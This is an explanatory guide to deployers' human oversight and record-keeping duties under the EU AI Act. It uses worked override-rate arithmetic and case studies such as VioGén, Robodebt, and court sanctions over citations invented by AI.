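Article 27 requires public bodies and certain other deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which must also set out what they will do if the expected risks occur, including how people can complain. They must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment if the facts change.

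The Commission published a draft template on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office prepared the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, following the structure of Article 27(1). Deployers will have to use the final version, and the duty to carry out the assessment applies from 2 December 2027. Those that want to start sooner can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, a five-phase guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, written mainly for public authorities.

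The 2026 amendments reduced some of the paperwork. The old Article 27(4), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the new assessment to complement any existing data protection impact assessment. The current text on Eduverse lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the new one.

Article 27 requires a description of oversight "according to the instructions for use", but not evidence that the oversight works. A town council that bought the CV-screening system could truthfully write that a recruiter confirms every rejection, as the instructions require, even if its recruiters miss most errors. The description would be more informative if it included the error rates from a seeded-error test and the minutes each recruiter has per case.

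### What an override rate can reveal

Screening software can usually report how often reviewers overrule it. Suppose the invented recruiters override 3% of the 10,000 recommendations, or 300, while 1,000 are wrong. Even if every override corrected an error, the recruiters caught only 300 of the 1,000 errors, and at least 700 got through. In general, as long as the override rate is below the error rate:

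highest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ error rate

Here that is 3% ÷ 10%, or 30%. The true share could be from zero to 30%, because some or all of the overrides may have replaced correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

An employer that knows how often the system is wrong can therefore use a low override rate to prove that review is failing. Good and bad reviewers can have the same override rate, so a higher rate can't prove that review is working. At the error rates in the invented baseline test, the recruiters would override 8.5% of recommendations over a year.

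Now suppose the override rate jumps from 8.5% to 20% after an update. If the recruiters still reject 40% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones, the system must now be wrong about 43% of the time, and the employer should call the vendor. If the system is as accurate as before and the recruiters still catch 40% of its errors, they must be rejecting about 18% of its correct recommendations, and the employer should talk to them. The employer can't tell which has happened from the override rate alone.

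Re-examination by colleagues shows how many of the errors recruiters catch. A random 5% of all applications would include only about 15 of the 300 overrides, so the employer should sample overrides separately. Suppose the colleagues judge 100 overrides and 500 accepted recommendations, and find that 60 of the overrides were justified and 42 of the accepted recommendations were wrong. Scaled up to the whole year, the recruiters caught about 180 errors and missed about 815, which means they caught roughly 18%, well below the ceiling of 30%. At six minutes each, the 600 cases take 60 hours to review.

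The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. Small groups need extra attention. If 5% of applicants have foreign qualifications, a random sample of 500 applicants includes only about 25 of them, enough to detect only a very large problem.

The checklist also suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, alongside the error detection rate. An employer should be careful not to turn override frequency into a target, because recruiters who have to override at least 10% of recommendations can meet that quota by overruling whichever ones are easiest to argue with.

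### Deciding in advance when to stop

The Act sets no error rate at which a deployer must suspend a system. An employer that waits for a problem before setting its own threshold will have to do so while managers are worrying about unfilled vacancies.

The invented employer could re-examine 100 accepted recommendations a month, which takes ten hours. At the error rate in its larger sample, it would normally find about eight wrong ones. If that rate had not changed, it would find 16 or more in only about one month in 100, so 16 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the true error rate among accepted recommendations doubled, each month's sample would have about a two in three chance of reaching the trigger. The check is therefore fairly good at detecting a large deterioration within a couple of months, but poor at detecting a small one.

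Some findings should trigger a pause without any counting, such as a wave of rejections for one nationality, or an update after which the system rejects every nurse from one agency.

Suspension is only realistic if the recruiters can work without the system. The employer receives about 190 applications a week. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to judge one unaided, the team will spend 32 hours a week on them, or four hours per recruiter. That is manageable for a few weeks if the employer has planned for it.

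Stopping the system doesn't help people it has already harmed. The EDPS points out that sample checks happen after the fact, so decisions may have taken effect before anyone finds the error, and people outside the sample may never get a correction. When the employer finds a fault, it should use the logs to identify every application it could have affected, then reopen those where the vacancy is still available.

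Article 26(5) doesn't specify when use may resume. A sensible condition is that the provider has explained the fault and that the new version has passed the employer's own test on 300 past applications.

### VioGén

Published override rates from real systems are scarce, and the best-known one, from Spain's VioGén system, is old. Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. An officer goes through a form with the woman, a formula turns the answers into a risk level, and the police choose protection measures to match. Officers can raise the level if they see more danger.

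The EDPS report on human oversight credits an external audit with the finding that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. That audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study. Spain has changed the system considerably since then, with a new form in March 2019 and a new protocol in January 2025, established by the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The 95% figure is therefore not good evidence of how the police use VioGén now.

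Eticas also restates the figure as 95% of police officers choosing not to alter the score, which is a different claim. If every officer changed one score in 20, 95% of scores would remain unaltered, but every officer would have changed some.

Even for 2014, the rate may understate the officers' influence, because they fill in the form that produces the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in greater danger could answer a borderline question in a way that raises the score, and so not need to override it. The same could happen in recruitment if staff learn to reword the job requirements until the system recommends the candidate they prefer.

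Accepting a low risk score can lead to deaths. A police officer in Madrid answered 35 questions about Lobna Hemid's situation, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and her husband later killed her (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). In an earlier case described by AlgorithmWatch, a judge refused to stop a father from seeing his two daughters, partly because of a low VioGén rating. The father killed them seven months after their mother went to the police.

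Eticas cites other research suggesting that officers become less willing to question the score as their workload grows. If that is right, a police force should compare override rates in quiet and busy weeks, as well as measuring the rate over a whole year.

### Prisons and job centres

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, which can influence decisions on leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff had departed from the algorithm's result in 3.2% of cases. That figure doesn't show how many of the accepted results were wrong, or whether staff improved the results they changed.

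At the Polish job centres that profiled unemployed people from 2014 to 2019, staff changed fewer than one profile in 100, according to the Polish digital rights foundation Panoptykon. Staff had been warned about ministry checks, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The low override rate is therefore weak evidence that staff agreed with the profiles.

The Spanish police changed more results than the Catalan prison staff or the Polish advisers, but that doesn't show they reviewed better unless each system's error rate is known. If VioGén's scores were wrong in 20% of cases, officers who changed 5% of the scores caught at most a quarter of the errors. If the Polish profiles were wrong in only 1% of cases, advisers who changed 0.5% could have caught half.

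### Insurance, welfare and hiring

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims that a system had flagged for rejection, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Review times are usually a poor guide to the quality of a review, but an average of 1.2 seconds is too short for the doctors to have been reading the files.

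A lawsuit against another American insurer, UnitedHealth, alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed denials based on its algorithm, and that over 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if both figures are right, the 90% can't be applied to all denials, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate suggests that the invented employer can learn very little from a lack of complaints by rejected applicants.

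Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume. The method was also faulty. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Careful staff might have stopped some of the notices, but the government needed to stop the whole system.

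Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday in California, alleging that its job-screening tools discriminate. He says he received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 the court allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. Workday denies the allegations. A rejection at that hour could also result from a simple rule, such as a required qualification. An employer facing the same complaint would want a log showing whether a recruiter had opened the application before the rejection went out.

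### When nobody knows the right answer

In each of these fields, the decision affects which outcomes anyone can observe. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and nobody learns whether a prisoner who is not released would have reoffended.

With VioGén, the police response can also change the outcome. AlgorithmWatch describes a leaked document from 2014 on 15 women killed that year by violent men they had reported. Fourteen of them had a low or "non-specific" rating. Whether this means the scores were useless depends on how many of all the women who reported abuse had those ratings. If 93% did, women with those ratings were killed at about the same rate as the others. The police may also have prevented some killings by protecting women with high scores, which would leave a larger share of the remaining deaths among women with low ones.

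A single killing does not show whether the score was wrong, either. A psychologist in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that about one woman in 10,000 is killed after reporting. When the risk is that rare, even a very good system will give low ratings to some women who are later killed. Antonio Pueyo, who has advised VioGén from the start, says it is impossible to know how many lives the system has saved.

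Employers can safely test some of their recruitment system's rejections. An employer could pick 50 rejected applicants at random each year and interview them anyway, with interviewers who don't know which candidates the system had rejected. At an hour each, the interviews would take 50 hours. If six of the 50 turned out to be strong candidates, the employer would know that many of the rejections were mistakes, although the true share of strong candidates among those rejected could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. Police and prison services can't run a similar test because they would have to withhold protection or release people at random.

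### Professionals who passed on unchecked output

People sometimes fail to check an AI output even when the right answer is easy to find. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and for standing by them when questioned. The judge also ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges whom ChatGPT had falsely named as having written the decisions.

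In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other, who built the brief on it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. Each firm apparently relied on the other to check the document, and having a second reviewer doesn't protect against errors if nobody has told them what to verify.

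Courts have also begun to examine what the organisation did beforehand. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases involving false citations. In one of them, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court held that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical and effective measures, and it would ask in future cases whether they had.

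The following month, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers at the law firm Butler Snow from a case because of invented citations. The judge did not sanction the firm itself, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. The two rulings suggest that an organisation's precautions can matter a great deal when its staff fail, although they concern lawyers' professional duties and not the AI Act.

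Clients can demand money back. Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. Its report for the Australian government on a system for enforcing welfare conditions cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a judgment about Robodebt. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model. The department that commissioned the report said its recommendations had not changed.

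Checking whether a court decision exists takes a minute or two, so these failures had little to do with how hard the errors were to spot. A firm could require a named person to open every cited source and record having done so before anyone sends out a document. At two minutes per citation, checking 30 citations takes an hour.

### The records an authority would want

Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities, but apart from the logs, Article 26 does not list documents to keep. The table below combines the Act's duties with items from the EDPS checklist. One checklist item is a competency matrix, a table of the skills each role requires. The employer can add a column showing who has them.

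| What the authority may ask | What the employer can show | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff follow the instructions? | Each version of the instructions, the provider's written replies, the employer's own rules, settings, update history and logs | A log may show that a recruiter opened a file, but not that they read it |
| Were the reviewers competent? | Competency matrix, training content and dates, assessments, and results from work without the AI | Competence may have declined since the last assessment |
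| Did they have authority and support? | A task description that allows overrides, workload limits, actual cases per hour and a contact for questions | Staff may still fear the consequences of overriding |
| Did the review catch errors? | Seeded-error tests, re-examined samples, override rates, and reasons for both overrides and acceptances | Small samples give uncertain rates |
| Did the employer act on problems? | Messages to the provider and authorities, decisions to suspend or resume, findings on causes, and reopened applications | Problems that nobody noticed |
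| Did it inform the people affected? | Dated notices to workers' representatives, staff and applicants | Whether people understood them |

The employer should create these records as it goes along. A training certificate dated after a recruiter's first live review could hurt the employer more than it helps, and a reason written months after a rejection is unlikely to convince anyone.

Some of the records show how individual recruiters perform, so data protection law applies to them, and in some countries the works council has a say in how the employer collects them. For most purposes, an authority should need only the team's error rates. The employer can keep individual results separately, restrict who sees them and delete them sooner.

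The employer can test its records by asking someone outside the team to reconstruct a rejection from five months ago. That person should be able to find which version of the system made the recommendation, which instructions applied, who reviewed it, what training the reviewer had completed and why the reviewer agreed. If they have to ask the recruiter what happened, a record is missing.
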